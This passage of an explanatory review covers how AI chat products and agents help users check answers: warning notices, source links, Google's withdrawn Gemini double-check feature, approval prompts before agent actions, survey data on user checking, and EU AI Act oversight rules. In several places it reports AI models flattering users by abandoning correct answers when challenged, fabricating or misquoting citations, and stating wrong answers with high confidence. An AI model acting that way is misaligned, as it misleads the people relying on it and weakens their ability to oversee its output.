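A system could also reduce friction as people tire. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Drag or Traction*, after one of six designers struggled with the last and most cryptic of three difficult displays. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so the difficulty may have come from the display rather than fatigue. Reducing friction is also risky for error checking, because tired people may be the most likely to miss a mistake. It would be safer to keep the checks for high-risk answers and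 drop the rest, provided that the risk estimates are good.

Short experiments cannot show whether any of these adjustments keep working. Zhou and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which they considered too short to adapt the schedule to each person. The alien puzzles took 20 minutes, and Chen and Gero's sessions about an hour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a two-week, 15-person trial of Dark Pita, a tool that points out manipulative website designs and lets people change them, but the trial did not test whether the tool changed behavior. The pocket card trial lasted three months, but the hospital residents seldom used the card. Chen and Gero propose letting people switch friction on and off, then studying when and why they use it over days or weeks.

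## What AI products and laboratories use

Few of the designs in these experiments have reached the chatbots that most people use. In late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot mostly leave checking to the user. Their developers warn that answers can be wrong, and some answers include links to sources. Some AI agents come closer to a forced check because they pause for the user's approval before acting.

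| Feature | Example | Forces a check? | Flags a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." | No | No |
| Source links | Gemini's Sources button | No | No |
| Claim-by-claim check | Gemini's double-check, apparently no longer available | No | Yes, if the user asked for it |
| Model's statement of doubt | "I'm not sure, but…" | No | Sometimes |
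| Approval request | Gemini Agent, before a purchase | Forces a decision, but people can approve without checking | No |

### Notices and links

ChatGPT's notice, as reported in Inside Telecom's *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* (2025), leaves people to work out which information is important and how to check it. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is more specific, listing wrong dates and definitions among the typical errors, along with made-up quotations, studies and citations. OpenAI advises people to always verify quotations, data, technical information and references. This is close to the list of claim types a flagging system would need, but it is on a separate page from the answers that contain those claims.

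Anthropic warns in *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* that quotations from Claude can look authoritative without any basis in fact. It asks users not to rely on Claude as their only source and to scrutinize high-stakes advice. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises users to double-check answers about people in particular.

Copilot Chat, part of Microsoft 365, displays the notice "AI results may be inaccurate". Some users found it too distracting and others found it too subtle, according to Microsoft (2025). In October 2025, the company told administrators that it would turn the notice off by default and let each organization switch it back on. By December 1, it had decided to keep the notice visible and let organizations make it bold and add a link to their own AI policy. Asböck, in *Extend the AI disclaimer in Copilot Chat*, found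 that the notice stayed on the screen in a test, although the settings text still described it as hidden unless an administrator enabled it. The notice doesn't suggest anything the reader could do. Bold type makes it easier to see, but it still looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Links give readers somewhere to check an answer. ChatGPT and Claude cite web pages when they search, and Gemini puts links within the answer or behind a Sources button. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* explains that some answers have no links and that the links may lead to content "related to parts of Gemini's response", so a linked page may not support the claim.

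An AI answer can cite a real source and still mislead readers who don't open it. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* warns that ChatGPT can misunderstand a source, misquote it or mix up details from several, and tells readers to make sure that the page supports the answer. Anthropic adds that the original may contain context that Claude left out. In Gemini, Google (2026) has introduced direct links to scientific papers, which it calls "verified scientific citations", though a working link shows only that the paper exists.

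### Google's double-check feature

Gemini used to have a feature that checked an answer statement by statement. The user clicked "Double-check response", and the software searched Google for content related to each statement and coloured the text. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* explained the colours:

- **Green:** the search found content that was probably similar to the statement.
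- **Orange:** the search found content that was probably different, or found nothing relevant.
- **No colour:** there was too little information to evaluate the statement, or it wasn't meant as a fact.

A date that other pages contradicted and a correct but obscure date that the search couldn't find could therefore both be orange, and users couldn't tell them apart without clicking. A missing colour was ambiguous too, because by these definitions a statement with little evidence could be either orange or unmarked. Green showed only that similar content existed, so a widely repeated mistake could be marked green. The feature also skipped code and some tables, so a table of figures could go unchecked.

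Microsoft's designers nevertheless treated it as an example of good practice. Their guideline *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* describes the colours as a visual expression of uncertainty, although they showed the result of a search, not the model's own uncertainty.

Google appears to have withdrawn Gemini's double-check feature. By October 2026, its help page described only source links. Google once advised parents to teach children how to use the feature. In a later version of that advice, it kept the heading "Double-check responses" but only asked parents to help children think critically. Google did not announce the removal in its *Release Notes* from September 2025 to July 2026. People who want to check Gemini's answers now have to choose the claims and run the searches themselves.

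### Doubts and approvals

A model can also flag a claim by writing that it isn't sure. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which low-confidence wording in an AI's explanations reduced people's confidence in its answers by about 25% and brought that confidence closer to the AI's accuracy. But this only works if the model expresses doubt about the claims that are likely to be wrong, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may express high confidence in a wrong answer.

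Asking a model to reconsider is not a safe way to check its answer. Passi and colleagues cite research in which models often apologized and changed their answers when challenged. In their example, a model locates the Taj Mahal correctly, then says it is in Australia when the user asks, "Are you sure?" This research is from early 2024 or before, and newer models may be less likely to do this.

Agents also ask users for approval. Gemini Agent, which Google launched in the United States in November 2025, can use a person's email and calendar and browse the web. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before critical actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. These requests come where a mistake would do the most harm, but they come late in the task. If the agent has compared products using a wrong measurement, the user could approve the purchase without seeing that measurement.

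A plan gives people something to check earlier. Ghosh and colleagues point out that it also changes the task, because users have to judge whether the AI's approach is suitable as well as whether the result is right. Software that requires users to click "approve" can't make them read the plan first, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

That experiment is a rare published test of a feature in everyday use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not report on these help pages how often people open a source link or catch an error. There appears to be no published trial of whether double-check helped people find mistakes. Outside researchers have tested a notice much like ChatGPT's on medical students and found no measurable effect.

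### How people check in practice

Most of these features are optional, so their value depends on whether and how people use them. Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, asked survey participants to describe in their own words whether, why and how they checked AI output, and analyzed 890 answers.

| What people reported | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Checking at least sometimes | 75% |
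| Always checking (included in the 75%) | 13% |
| Checking rarely or not at all | 24% |
| Comparing the output with other sources | 25% |
| Checking when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew | 11% |

The last two figures are probably too low, because people wrote whatever came to mind instead of going through a list of methods and reasons. The 75% may overstate fact-checking, since some people meant that they read the output for grammar, tone or relevance.

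People checked the AI's answers because they had seen it make mistakes, because the task was important, or because they didn't want to look foolish at work. One person's employer required it. Most of those who compared sources used a search engine or other websites, and some opened the links in the answer. A few asked a second AI tool, and others asked a human expert.

Common reasons for not checking were that people used AI only for unimportant things or that they trusted it. Some had checked at first but stopped after the answers kept turning out right, which may have been sensible. Others thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

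Kelley and colleagues worry that people who check only what looks suspicious will miss errors that look normal. Claude's citation in the copyright case was such an error, because it had a plausible title and a working link.

In the full sample, 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said that it never does. Most people therefore already believe what a notice that AI can make mistakes would tell them, and lack of awareness is not the main obstacle. However, the survey dates from May 2025, and Kelley and colleagues note that people may become more or less inclined to check as errors become rarer or more subtle.

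### What companies advise designers to do

Kelley and colleagues advise companies to stop repeating vague warnings and to give people specific instructions for checking answers. Some participants wanted to know exactly what to do and how to do it quickly. The researchers also recommend telling users how companies test their models and that the models are improving. Participants liked those messages, but nobody measured whether they made people check more. Hearing that a product is "constantly improving" could easily make people check less.

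Passi and colleagues, in their 2024 review for Microsoft, drew more on experiments. They distinguish explanations of why an AI gave an answer from explanations that help people verify it, and recommend the second kind when verifying is easier than doing the task. Confirming a spell-checker's correction, for example, is easier than finding the mistake. They describe three forms that this help can take:

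- **Background facts.** In one experiment, people agreed with 61% of wrong answers without background information and 47% with it. But background information also made people more confident in their own judgements, even when the information was wrong.
- **Arguments for and against a claim.** In a fact-checking experiment, these raised accuracy by about 20% in cases where a one-sided explanation was wrong. In Google DeepMind's later and larger experiment, a debate between two AI outputs had no measurable benefit.
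- **AI critiques.** Critiques that pointed out flaws helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries. They could also give people a worse opinion of the output.

The review classifies critiques as cognitive forcing functions, although a reader can ignore a critique. A question that the reader has to answer would be a better example. For an AI's claim that technology stocks give the highest returns, Passi and colleagues suggest asking in what situations they might not.

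They also advise against using every measure at once, because the added effort can backfire, and they tell designers to test each measure with real users on the intended task. That caution has held up better than their suggestion to experiment with highlighting uncertain words. When they made that suggestion, they could cite the large gain in the car-search experiment, but highlighting did not significantly improve people's judgement in later experiments with logic and medical questions.

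Passi and colleagues based their advice on verification partly on *Co-audit* (2023), a Microsoft paper about tools for double-checking AI-generated content. They argue that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let the user verify everything, as long as it makes checking easy enough. Microsoft researchers have since worked with Ghosh to test two questions about an AI's plan, but neither clearly did better than an ordinary "Proceed" button.

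The laboratories have tested more elaborate tools with people who rate AI answers. Google DeepMind gave raters evidence for each claim, and OpenAI gave reviewers written critiques of code. On these help pages, neither company describes a similar tool for ordinary users.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Those people must also be able to disregard or override the output. For most systems, the Act leaves the choice of interface to the company.

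These rules don't apply yet because an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley says has been in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Garrigues, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, in fields such as education and employment, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amendment left the human oversight duties for the listed uses unchanged.

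Knowing that AI can be wrong may not protect people very well. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice from ChatGPT lowered physicians' scores even though they had been trained in AI. A company that wanted to do more than inform its users would have to test whether they reject wrong output.

Most everyday chatbot use falls outside the high-risk rules. A separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on August 2, 2026, but this disclosure doesn't help them find errors in its answers.
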